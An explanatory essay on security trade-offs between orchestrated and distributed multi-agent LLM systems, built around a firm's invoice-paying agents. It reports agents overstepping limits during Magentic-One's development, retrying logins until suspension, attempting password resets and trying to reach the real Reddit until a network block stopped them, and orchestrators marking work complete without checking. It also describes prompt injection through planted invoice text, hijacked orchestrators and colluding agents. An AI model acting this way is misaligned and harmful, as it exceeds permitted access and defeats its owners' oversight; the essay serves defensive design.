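# Central orchestration or distributed control: security trade-offs in systems of AI agents

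## How groups of AI agents are directed, and who might attack them

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a task in steps and can act outside the conversation. The model alone only produces text. Software around it, called scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back, so the agent can repeatedly plan, act and observe what happened. What the agent can do depends on its tools, the outside software it may call, such as a browser, a command shell or a payment system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), the Australian Gradient Institute's guide for organisations, lists invoice processing among the uses of agents.

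Many jobs involve more than one agent. In an example from the same guide, when a company hires someone, an HR agent has to coordinate with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that sets up pay. Under orchestrated control, one agent or program, called the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents and collects the results. Under distributed control, the agents decide among themselves who does what next, with no central decision-maker.

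Engineers disagree about whether central or distributed control is safer. Some favour an orchestrator because it lets people monitor and stop the work from one place. Others want control spread out so that no single failure brings down the whole system. Still others think the arrangement matters less than having ordinary software outside the agents that blocks forbidden actions.

### The arrangements

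Much of the literature sorts systems by topology, the pattern of who may send messages to whom. In a star, every message passes through a hub. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the hub as an orchestrator that mediates all communication, so the working agents never message one another directly. *Magentic-One* (2024) is an example. Its orchestrator first writes a "task ledger" of known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses, then uses a description of each team member to draw up a step-by-step plan. It then repeatedly checks, among other things, whether the work is progressing, and issues the next instruction to one of the specialised agents. If the plan is failing, it revises the ledger and starts again.

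In a chain, agents work in a fixed order, and each receives the output of the one before. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a version in which one agent writes the whole plan at the start and passes it to the first agent in line. Each agent then does its part and forwards the plan.

In a mesh, agents talk peer to peer and none has authority over the rest. PANDA's mesh chooses a plan by election. Several agents each propose a plan, all of them rank the proposals, the lowest-ranked drop out, and the remaining authors revise until one plan is left. Reaching agreement this way takes time. If every agent reads every other agent's answer, *n* agents exchange *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round, which is 12 for four agents and 90 for ten.

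A hierarchy is a star in which the agents connected to the hub may be hubs themselves. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) class it as a hybrid because the upper levels plan centrally while the lower levels keep some freedom in how they carry out the plan.

Agents can also coordinate without addressing one another, by reading and writing a shared board (called a blackboard in older literature). *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, DeLM, built from a task queue and a running log. Any agent may add a task to the queue or claim an open one. The first claim wins, and each agent may hold only one unfinished claim at a time. Agents post findings and failed approaches to the log. They can't edit old entries, so they post corrections as new ones. DeLM has "no privileged planner", but other boards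 have something close to one. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through the board, but a control unit picks which of them acts next.

The last arrangement, hop-by-hop delegation, matters most for what follows, because it goes furthest in doing without a plan. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, set it out roughly as follows:

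1. The user's task goes to the agent whose advertised abilities fit it best.
2. That agent splits the work into a part it can do and a part it cannot, and does the first part. It may also decide to do nothing itself.
3. It picks a successor, using the advertised abilities of its neighbours and its own memory of similar past tasks.
4. It sends the successor the original task, all the work completed so far, and a description of the work that remains.
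5. The successor repeats the process. Whichever agent judges that nothing remains returns the result to the user.

*AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) works in a similar way. In a hop-by-hop run, nobody fixes the order beforehand and no agent ever holds the overall plan, although a diagram drawn afterwards looks just like a chain.

### Three meanings of "centralised"

"Centralised" can describe who plans the task, who carries the messages, or who owns and administers the agents. A system can be centralised in one of these respects and distributed in another.

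A system can distribute planning among its agents while running their network centrally. *Internet of Agents* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that connects agents from different developers, running on different devices. The agents search for partners, form their own teams and choose who speaks next, but one server registers every agent, answers every search and routes every message. PANDA can do nearly the reverse. It links independently administered agents over a peer-to-peer network with no central registry, but a team on that network may choose to work as a star, with one orchestrator planning for everybody.

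| System | Who plans | Who carries the messages | Who owns the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magentic-One* | One orchestrator | The orchestrator | Whoever runs the system |
| DeLM, from Mao and colleagues | The agents, by adding and claiming tasks | A shared log and queue | Whoever runs the system |
| Internet of Agents, from Chen and colleagues | The agents, in group chats | One central server | Several parties |
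| PANDA with a star team, from Laws and Nita-Rotaru | One orchestrator per team | The orchestrator within a team; peers across the network | Several parties |

Planning, message-carrying and ownership each affect security differently. An attacker who takes over the planner can redirect the work. One who takes over the message carrier can read, delay or drop messages, even if that component does no planning. Because messages pass through it, the carrier is also a convenient place to keep a log or cut off a misbehaving agent. Laws and colleagues point out that a shared board remains a central, vulnerable component even in systems with no planner. Ownership determines who may inspect an agent, repair it or switch it off. Reid and colleagues confine their guide to agents under one organisation's control, and they warn that such control does not make the group safe, because agents that are each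 safe alone can still fail together. When agents have several owners, no single organisation has authority over all of them.

A claim that "decentralised systems are more secure" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of the three things is decentralised.

### A firm that pays its suppliers

Suppose a firm uses four agents to pay supplier invoices. The mail agent reads incoming messages and extracts the invoice. The ledger agent checks it against the firm's orders and past payments. The approval agent decides whether the payment meets the firm's rules, and the payment agent can send money from the firm's bank account. A clerk in the accounts department starts each run.

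With an orchestrator, the system looks like this:

```
                      clerk
                        |
                   ORCHESTRATOR
            /        |        |        \
         mail     ledger   approval   payment
         agent    agent     agent      agent
```

The orchestrator asks the mail agent for the invoice, passes the supplier's name and the amount to the ledger agent, sends the answer to the approval agent, and, if the payment is approved, tells the payment agent to pay. Each worker sees only what the orchestrator sends it. The payment agent might receive only an amount, an account number and an instruction to pay.

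With hop-by-hop delegation, the same invoice might travel like this:

```
clerk --> mail agent --> ledger agent --> approval agent --> payment agent --> clerk

          (each agent does its part, then picks the next)
```

The mail agent reads the invoice, notes what it found, and chooses to pass the task to the ledger agent. By the time the task reaches the payment agent, it includes the clerk's original request and everything the earlier agents reported, so the payment agent has more information than it would in a star. The line in the drawing is only one possible route, though. The ledger agent might send the invoice back to the mail agent because a page is missing. It might also treat the amount as too small to need approval and send the invoice straight to the payment agent, and nothing in the basic arrangement would prevent that. An orchestrator can also skip the approval agent, but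 the firm then knows which component made the mistake.

### Five attackers

Conventional software keeps data and instructions apart, so a well-built database treats whatever is typed into a name field as a name, even if it is a command. Language models have no such separation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) describes natural language as at once the input data, the control logic and the protocol by which components communicate. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can therefore try to give it orders. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

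Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, traces the weakness to how agents rank their inputs. An agent should put its developer's instructions first, then those of the operator who deploys it, then the user's, and give the least weight to anything it finds in its environment, but most implementations treat what the agent finds there as highly trustworthy. Here, a component trusts an input if it acts on the input without checking it. Each of the five attackers below relies on a different missing check.

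A malicious user is authorized to give the system tasks and gives it a harmful one, abusing the agents' trust in whoever sets the task. In experiments by Hagag and colleagues, this attacker only writes instructions and does not change the model or the system's code. At the firm, the attacker would be a clerk who requests a payment to a company he secretly owns.

An attacker who plants text needs no access to the firm beyond an email address. Sending an invoice with a hidden instruction to skip the approval step is prompt injection, whereas sending one with only a false account number is ordinary fraud that might also fool a human clerk. The attacker exploits the trust placed in text the system reads, and may aim to cause a single harmful action or to change which agent the system calls next (control-flow hijacking).

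A compromised worker agent serves the attacker, either from the day it joined or after being taken over later, perhaps through planted text. Laws and colleagues assume that it can send any message to users or other agents, ignore a task, or stall. They also assume that it cannot forge messages from other agents or alter those agents, that it sees only the work that reaches it, and that it does not conspire with other hostile agents. That last assumption favors the defender. The attacker exploits trust between agents. For example, if the ledger agent reports that an invoice matches an order, the approval agent has little reason to check again.

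A compromised orchestrator abuses the trust that subordinates place in its instructions and that the clerk places in its final report. Reid and colleagues observe that delegates under an orchestrator generally cannot see the full task. A payment agent ordered to pay therefore cannot tell whether the approval agent was asked. Hop-by-hop delegation has no permanent orchestrator for an attacker to capture, but whichever agent holds the task at a given moment has some of the same power over everything downstream of it.

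An outsider can attack an open network by abusing its admission procedure. In the Internet of Agents, a newcomer registers with a description of its skills, and other agents search those descriptions for partners. If the firm hired its ledger checks from such a network, a fraudster could register an agent described as good at them. PANDA also requires an existing member to certify the newcomer after seeing proof of its identity from outside the network. The certificate binds a cryptographic key to that identity and to the advertised skills. Each agent sets the longest chain of certificates it will accept. With a limit of two, an agent that relies on its own judgement trusts the agents it certified and the agents those certified. The certificate establishes who the newcomer is, but Laws and colleagues point out that certification schemes do not deal with malicious conduct by agents that were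 properly admitted. A malicious agent that has been admitted is in effect a compromised worker, and the firm has no authority to inspect or repair it.

The categories overlap because attackers often use planted text to compromise a worker. A study that begins with an agent already hostile leaves out the difficulty of taking it over, so its figures will look worse than those of a study that begins with an email containing planted text.

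### What to compare, and how to count

Four properties decide how well an arrangement stands up to these attackers.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker's input can influence it. Chu places these points at the boundaries where one component trusts what another provides, treating a tool's output as fact, a retrieved memory as reliable, or a peer's message as honest because of the peer's role. At the firm, these points include the mailbox, the ledger, the clerk's request and every message between agents. In an open network, they also include the admission procedure.

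Containment is the degree to which damage, whether from an attack or an accidental error, stays where it began. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K", and whose purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units.

Auditability is the ability to establish afterwards who did what. It requires an execution trace, the ordered record of messages, decisions and actions in one run. Investigators use the trace to try to work out which agent caused a failure and at which step, a task called failure attribution. In a mesh, the trace has to be pieced together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends attaching an identifier to every task and passing it on with each delegation, and warns that without one the search for a root cause becomes intractable. Where several parties own the agents, pieces of the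 trace are also spread across their machines, and a compromised agent may have written some of those pieces.

Recovery means stopping the system, removing the faulty part and returning to a sound state. PANDA's agents regularly ping one another. If one fails to answer, several others try to reach it before the network declares it dead. The team then replans without it, using any backup agents it recruited. This helps with crashes, but a compromised agent can still answer every ping on time, and replanning cannot recover money that has already been transferred out of a bank.

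Most experiments on these questions report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal, which depends on how "attempt" and "success" are defined. Hagag and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no measure hides too much, so they sort each attempt into one of four outcomes: the system refuses while planning, an agent refuses after receiving its part, some harmful action takes place but the task stays unfinished, or the harmful task is completed. Counting the third outcome as a success can raise the rate considerably. They also record how often each system completes harmless tasks, because a system that refuses everything would get a perfect security score despite being useless.

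The choice of denominator causes as much trouble. When the attacker is a compromised agent, a study could divide successful attacks by all the tasks the system handled or only by those that reached that agent. Suppose the firm handles 100 invoices, 40 pass through a compromised ledger agent, and 20 of those end in a wrong payment (the numbers are invented). The attack success rate is 50% of the invoices the agent touched, but 20% of all invoices. The first figure measures how much harm the agent does with the invoices it receives. The second is closer to what the firm loses, but it also depends on routing, which differs between an orchestrator that sends every invoice to the ledger agent and a hop-by-hop system in which some invoices never reach it.

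## The case for a central orchestrator

Anthropic and Microsoft both favour an orchestrator in their advice to companies on building groups of agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compares five ways to coordinate agents and recommends that most teams start with an orchestrator and subagents, because this "handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead". Microsoft (2025) recommends an orchestrator that directs specialised agents, such as one that makes wire transfers.

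That advice is mostly about getting work done. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for attacks on groups of agents, makes the security case more directly, saying that routing every decision through one agent "enforces structured control, accountability, and oversight". The case rests on four claims about the orchestrator: it sees the whole task, it can check every message, its log covers the whole run, and stopping it stops everything.

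### Two orchestrators at work

*Magentic-One*, from Microsoft Research, handles its task ledger and plan in an outer loop and directs the work in an inner one. On each pass of the inner loop, the orchestrator answers five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team looping or repeating itself?
3. Is the team making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent get?

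Whenever the orchestrator finds that the agents are repeating themselves or not making progress, it adds one to a counter. In the published experiments, once the counter passed two, the orchestrator returned to the outer loop, worked out what might have gone wrong, and replanned. Every agent then cleared its working memory and restarted. A run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. The plan is only "a hint", and neither the orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow it exactly.

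To find out what the ledgers contribute, the developers swapped this orchestrator for a simpler one that only picks the next speaker. With models from 2024, performance fell by 31% on practice questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. Both versions had a central agent choosing who went next, so the result is evidence for planning and progress-tracking but little evidence about central versus distributed control. The developers left open whether a peer-to-peer version would do better on some tasks.

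Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the research, creates subagents that search in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to create more. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Such systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributes much of the benefit to this extra token use. Here too the comparison was with a single agent, not with the same models working without a leader.

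### Paying an invoice through a hub

Suppose a familiar supplier's invoice arrives with a new bank account number. The ledger agent correctly reports a matching order, and the approval agent correctly reports that the amount is within the limit, but no agent has checked the account. An orchestrator whose plan includes that check can notice that it wasn't done. In a hop-by-hop run, the payment agent would also receive the other agents' reports, but it would have no plan to compare them with. Catching such omissions is the practical value of what Anthropic's 2026 guide calls "a coherent view of the overall goal".

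But the orchestrator's view depends on what the workers report. If the ledger agent replies only that the invoice matches an order, the orchestrator may never learn that the account is new. According to the same guide, critical details often disappear after several handoffs through the hub.

Messages are easier to check with a central orchestrator, which has one connection to each worker, than in a mesh, where every pair of agents may have its own connection. The orchestrator can also limit what it passes on. If it sends the payment agent only the amount and account number from an invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice never reaches the agent that can move money.

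But a central point for checking messages helps only if something checks them there. None of Magentic-One's five questions is about whether an action is permitted. When its developers used a language model to classify the system's errors, the second most common type was insufficient verification, which meant marking a task complete without properly checking the data. At the firm, an orchestrator like this might accept the ledger agent's report without checking it and move on to approval.

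The hub's log should help if the payment turns out to be wrong. An auditor can use a single file to trace the payment back from the instruction to pay, through the approval, to the original invoice. Anthropic also considers an orchestrator's decisions easier to follow than a cascade of events passing between agents.

Developers still have to build the log when a system has a hub. Users of Anthropic's research system complained that agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or broken tools until they added full tracing. Logs can also be very long. Magentic-One's developers found its logs so slow to read by hand that they had a model write a post-mortem for each task. A log of the hub's messages shows what the ledger agent reported but not which records it opened, unless the firm also logs the worker agents.

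Stopping the system looks like the simplest of the controls a central orchestrator offers. If the payment agent acts only on the orchestrator's instructions, the clerk can halt the orchestrator to keep any invoice still awaiting approval from being paid. The clerk may also be able to step in before work begins. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the orchestrator works out a plan with the user before carrying it out, so a clerk could object to a plan that lacks an approval step.

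Developers can also set automatic limits. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announces a stable release of the Magentic design in which the developer caps the number of rounds, stalls and restarts. The example allows ten rounds, three stalls and two restarts. Within these caps, according to the announcement, "everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call". The caps keep the agents from running forever, but the agents could still make a wrong payment within ten rounds.

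Halting the orchestrator may also leave workers running. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they ran. A payment agent halfway through a batch of transfers might likewise carry on unless the firm can stop it separately. A single point of control can also stop the system unintentionally, and Anthropic acknowledges that a coordinator's failure "halts everything".

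### The reference monitor

Computer security had a version of this idea long before language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's findings on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write a program to subvert the operating system and read other people's files. It held that engineers had to design protection against such a user into a system from the start and could not add it later.

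The Air Force's work led to the concept of a reference monitor, a component that stands between the users and programs on a machine and everything they might read or change. It allows or refuses each access according to a fixed policy. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions:

- **Always invoked.** No access can go around it.
- **Tamper-proof.** Nobody can alter it without authorisation.
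- **Small enough to verify.** People can inspect it thoroughly enough to establish that it works correctly.

The last condition is needed because testing alone is not enough, as Anderson's panel explained. At the time, organisations hired "tiger teams" to try to break into their computers, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. The panel argued that even if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown, because the team might have missed a flaw.

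Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight design principles, two of which closely match these conditions. "Complete mediation" requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that this makes the design easier to test and validate.

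An orchestrator resembles a reference monitor because everything seems to pass through it. A language-model orchestrator nevertheless fails all three conditions.

The orchestrator is not always invoked, because it mediates messages between agents but not their actions in the outside world. At the firm, the payment agent can send money from the bank account without messaging the orchestrator again. Some content may also bypass the orchestrator by design. Anthropic recommends that subagents save certain outputs, such as code and reports, to outside storage and give the orchestrator only a reference. This preserves detail, but the orchestrator may never read what the subagent wrote.

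An attacker may also be able to change the orchestrator's decisions without touching its code, for example by putting a sentence in an invoice that the mail agent relays. *Magentic-One* anticipated in 2024 that attackers would plant instructions in online material for agents to find. For this reason, some designs, such as CaMeL, keep untrusted text away from the planning model, but an ordinary orchestrator has to read its workers' reports to do its job.

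Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Nobody can inspect a large language model and determine what it will do with every possible invoice. Reid and colleagues note that a small change in wording can sharply alter an agent's behaviour, and that an agent can respond differently to identical inputs because the model samples its output at random. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how its subagents behaved. A firm that tests its orchestrator on a thousand invoices, like one that hires a tiger team, therefore learns about the failures the tests found but cannot rule out others.

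During Magentic-One's development, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. In other runs, agents realised that a practice forum was not the real Reddit and tried to visit the real one. An orchestrator was in charge throughout, but it was a network restriction the developers had put in place beforehand that stopped the visit to Reddit.

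### Putting the check beside the hub

Defenders of central control can accept all this and still argue that the hub is the natural place to attach ordinary software that does meet the conditions. Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at a large retailer. Microsoft's engineers and the retailer chose a coordinator that calls on separate agents for jobs such as searching the product catalogue and managing orders. They put a gateway between the coordinator and those agents, using conventional software to check credentials and trace requests. Several coordinators could share the same agents, and the gateway gave the retailer one place to manage those checks.

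The firm could put a similar gateway in front of its payment agent. The approval agent would record each approved supplier, account and amount directly with the gateway, which would reject any payment instruction that didn't match. The gateway would only compare these fields and never interpret the invoice's text, so an instruction hidden there could not affect the check. A programmer could read the whole rule in a few minutes. An attacker who took over the orchestrator could not use it to order an unapproved payment, but could still try to get a payment approved by giving the approval agent false information.

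This is a good defence, but most of the protection comes from the gateway. To be sure that nothing bypasses the gateway, the firm would have to put it between the payment agent and the bank, where it would work just as well in a hop-by-hop system. The orchestrator's remaining advantage is convenience, because a firm that already sends all its messages through one place has fewer connections to cover when it adds checks. That matters to a small team with limited time, but the hub also has drawbacks, including delay, which was noticeable in the retailer's first tests even when the coordinator used only two agents.

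### When the hub is wrong

A gateway can enforce an approval rule, but it can't check whether the orchestrator has interpreted the task correctly. Reid and colleagues warn that an orchestrator's limitations "can become system-wide bottlenecks". If the orchestrator splits tasks inconsistently, picks the wrong specialist or handles complicated cases badly, every agent downstream works from its mistakes.

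If a supplier's invoice deducts a credit for returned goods, the orchestrator might leave out the deduction when it passes on the details. The ledger agent would then match the full amount to the order, the approval agent would approve it and the payment agent would overpay, even though all three handled the information they received correctly. Reid and colleagues point out that agents tend to accept a flawed input from a peer where a human colleague might question it, so extra agents add less protection than extra clerks would.

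Anthropic had a milder form of this problem when its lead agent at first gave subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers improved the results by teaching the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Because the fault was in the lead agent, one fix helped every subagent, which is an advantage of central control.

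Reid and colleagues rate orchestrated systems as less exposed than distributed ones to agents reinforcing one another's errors, misjudging what their peers know, or pursuing conflicting goals. They do not conclude that organisations should avoid orchestrators. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and their guide does not cover deliberate attacks.

An attacker who took over the orchestrator could exploit the same dependence. If the firm also relies on the orchestrator to write the log and carry out the stop command, the attacker may gain control of both, so the firm needs to handle logging and stopping in software that the orchestrator can't change.

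## The case for distributed control

Supporters of distributed control see an orchestrator's power to mislead every other agent as a reason to do without one. Yang and colleagues, who built AgentNet, argue that a central controller leaves the whole system vulnerable if it fails or is overloaded. When agents make decisions among themselves, the failure of one component cannot stop all the work, and an attacker cannot gain control of the whole system by compromising one component.

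Supporters also argue that several agents see the work and can object to it, that each owner can keep its own data, and that the group can replace one agent while the others keep working.

An objection could help with the invoice if an orchestrator might leave out the credit for returned goods. In a hop-by-hop run, the mail agent's report of the credit travels with the task, so the ledger, approval and payment agents each have a chance to notice that the amount is too high. They may still miss the error, because agents tend to accept flawed input from their peers, as Reid and colleagues warned.

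### Agents with different owners

The case for distributed control is strongest when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose the firm wants its agents to settle invoices directly with a supplier's billing agent and a bank's payment agent. The supplier is unlikely to let a customer's orchestrator direct its billing agent, and the bank is unlikely to let either company direct its payment agent. Laws and Nita-Rotaru point out that there may be no party everyone trusts to vouch for all the agents. Without distributed control, the organisations may then be unable to have their agents cooperate at all.

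An orchestrator might also need to see data that its owners want to keep private. In a distributed system, the supplier's billing agent can confirm that an invoice is genuine without sharing its records. AgentNet's agents likewise store their memories locally. But Laws and colleagues caution that local storage does not guarantee confidentiality, because an agent can pass sensitive details to later agents without the requester's knowledge. In a hop-by-hop run, the bank would see whatever the firm's agents had written about the supplier, whereas an orchestrator could have withheld it.

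Separate ownership creates security problems of its own. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, have in mind such cases as rival firms' agents planning deliveries together. They describe several ways this could go wrong:

- **Impersonation.** Without a shared authority to verify identities, one agent can pose as another.
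- **Conflicting interests.** Each agent serves its owner, so a supplier's agent might withhold a fact that would lower the bill.
- **Collusion.** Two agents can strike a deal that neither owner can fully audit, for example when one holds private data and the other controls a payment system.
- **Separate records.** Legal and privacy rules prevent the owners from pooling all their logs, so a bad decision is hard to trace to the message that caused it.
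- **Shared learning.** If agents learn from one another's results, an attacker who corrupts the feedback in one organisation can change how agents behave in the others.

Ko and colleagues want developers to delay large-scale deployment until they have solved these problems. Their scenarios are plausible but are supported by argument rather than measurements. Most of the problems come from having several owners, so letting one owner run an orchestrator would not solve them and would give that owner more power over the others.

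### How AgentNet hands on a task

AgentNet gives each agent a capability vector, a list of numbers that scores it on abilities such as reasoning, language and knowledge. Each agent has a router, which decides what to do with a task, and an executor, which does the work. Both rely on a language model, and each has a memory of steps the agent took in earlier tasks. A task moves through the system like this:

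1. The system estimates which abilities the task needs and writes them as another vector. It uses fixed rules for simple tasks and a language model for compound ones. The task goes to the agent whose vector is most similar.
2. That agent's router retrieves the most relevant steps from its memory and uses them as examples.
3. The router then chooses whether to forward the task unchanged, do all of it, or split it.
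4. After a split, the agent sends the unfinished part to the agent whose vector fits best. It passes on its results but not its reasons for the split, so that a mistake in its reasoning is less likely to mislead the next agent.
5. Once the task is finished, the system updates the agents' capability vectors, their memories and the strength of the connections between them.

Suppose the vectors used for matching have only two entries, one for reading documents and one for checking accounts. The remaining work needs (0.2, 0.9), the mail agent has (0.9, 0.2) and the ledger agent has (0.3, 0.8). Cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, is 0.99 for the ledger agent and 0.42 for the mail agent, so the ledger agent gets the work.

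The connections change according to a simple rule:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × *S*

Here *S* measures how well the latest handoff went, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. Every connection's weight starts at 1. If α is 0.8 and the first two handoffs fail completely, the weight drops to 0.64. AgentNet removes connections whose weights fall below a threshold, so the network can gradually stop sending work to a bad agent without anyone ordering it to.

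The rule only works if someone knows which tasks succeeded, and a firm that pays a fraudster might not find out for weeks. Yang and colleagues trained AgentNet on questions with known answers. Laws and colleagues note that the vectors, connections and memories stay fixed after training, because there are no more known answers to learn from.

With three agents running GPT-4o-mini, AgentNet answered 86% of 100 reasoning questions correctly, while MetaGPT, which gives agents fixed roles in a set workflow, answered 53%. Another system, GPTSwarm, also scored 86%. AgentNet's score fell to 76% without the learning phase, so at least some of its lead came from memory and practice. Yang and colleagues also built a version with one global router, which is a closer test of central control, but their discussion claims only that AgentNet beat routers that made random choices. They call AgentNet fault-tolerant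 but did not test what happens when an agent crashes.

### Replacing a failed agent

Laws and Nita-Rotaru did run that test, giving several systems questions that required facts from two Wikipedia pages and crashing at least one agent during every task. They counted a task as complete if the system gave any answer, right or wrong. Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator, completed none of the tasks, but AgentNet and the Internet of Agents completed none either. PANDA completed all of them, whether its teams worked as a star, a chain or a mesh.

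How a system recovers from failures seems to matter more than whether it has an orchestrator, since AgentNet failed without one and PANDA's star succeeded with one. In PANDA's chain, each agent keeps a copy of the work it hands over until its successor confirms passing the task on. If the successor fails before then, the agent finds a replacement with the same skill and sends it the copy. In the star, the orchestrator replaces failed workers. It can also save its progress with a peer, so a new orchestrator can resume the task if the first one crashes.

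In another test, one agent kept running but always returned an unrelated search result. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one when every agent could search the whole Wikipedia collection. The no-fault figures come from a separate test under a heavier workload, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| System | No faulty agent | One faulty agent |
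|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| AgentNet | 67.5% | 1.0% |
| Internet of Agents | 72.5% | 24.5% |
| PANDA, star | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| PANDA, chain | 64.5% | 58.5% |
| PANDA, mesh | 70.0% | 69.5% |

AgentNet did so badly because the faulty agent appeared able to answer the questions and often returned its wrong answer directly, before any other agent could object. When each agent could search only half the collection, AgentNet did better than Magentic-One (22.5% against 6.5%). Even with that restriction, replacing the faulty agent kept PANDA at about 50% or higher.

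These are good results for replacing agents one at a time, although the developers were testing their own system and the faulty agent made no attempt to hide. Laws and colleagues say that PANDA does not defend against malicious agents. In their experiments on a simplified hop-by-hop system, a single hostile agent could make every task fail.

### Agreement when some agents lie

Without a leader, agents that disagree need a way to settle on a decision, even if one of them is lying. A liar is especially troublesome when it tells different peers different things. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a term that covers any misbehaviour by a component. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the name, describing generals around a city who try to agree by messenger on whether to attack, with traitors among them.

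In their version, one general sends an order to the others. All the loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the sender is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

Three participants can't cope with one liar. Suppose the ledger agent tells the approval and payment agents whether to pay an invoice. The payment agent receives "pay", but the approval agent reports that it received "hold". Either the ledger agent sent them different instructions or the approval agent is lying, and the payment agent can't tell which.

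Adding the mail agent as a third receiver solves the problem. Each receiver sends the other two the report it received from the ledger agent and follows the majority of the three reports. If the approval agent lies, the payment and mail agents still each have two reports of "pay" and one of "hold". If the ledger agent lies, the three receivers are honest and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. The firm's four agents can therefore tolerate one liar. To tolerate two, the firm would need seven agents, and settling a single order would take 156 messages instead of 9.

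The proof that this method works assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, that agents can detect a missing message, and that honest agents follow the procedure exactly. Unforgeable signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 requirement, because a sender that signs two contradictory orders reveals that it is dishonest. Signatures can also help investigators establish who did what.

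The agents can agree on a wrong decision. If the mail agent accepts a forged invoice, all four agents can agree on the fraudster's account number. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended using several separate sources for any important input. The firm could, for example, phone the supplier on a number it already has.

### How much a vote helps

A vote can also catch honest mistakes. Suppose five agents each decide whether a bank account belongs to a supplier, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

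10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The majority is therefore wrong only 5.8% of the time. But if the agents always make the same errors, the figure returns to 20%. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. Adding more agents could reduce that to 10% but no further.

A hostile agent also does damage out of proportion to its one vote in five. If it always votes for the wrong answer, the group fails whenever at least two of the other four agents make a mistake, which happens 18% of the time. With three hostile agents, the attacker wins every vote. Ko and colleagues warn that colluding agents from several organisations could outvote an honest minority.

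Agents built on the same language model are likely to share some errors, since they have the same training. A planted instruction that fools one may also fool the others. The 3*f* + 1 rule offers no protection when a single weakness compromises every agent.

Using different models might help, but the evidence is limited. When Yang and colleagues gave AgentNet's agents different models, accuracy on 100 reasoning questions rose from 79% to 85% in teams of five but fell from 86% to 81% in teams of three. Those differences amount to five or six questions. The test also didn't measure whether team members made the same mistakes.

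### Can language models reach agreement?

Classical methods assume that honest participants given the same information will reach the same result, but language models may not, because they sample their outputs randomly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of four, eight and sixteen agents on a very easy problem. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on any one of those numbers.

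Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Warning the larger model that hostile agents might be present, when none were, reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Even one made successful agreement collapse. The groups rarely settled on a bad number and mostly ran out of time. For the firm, that would mean unpaid invoices more often than fraudulent payments, which is usually the better way to fail. But the hostile agents had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't tell different agents different things, which is what makes the generals' problem so hard.

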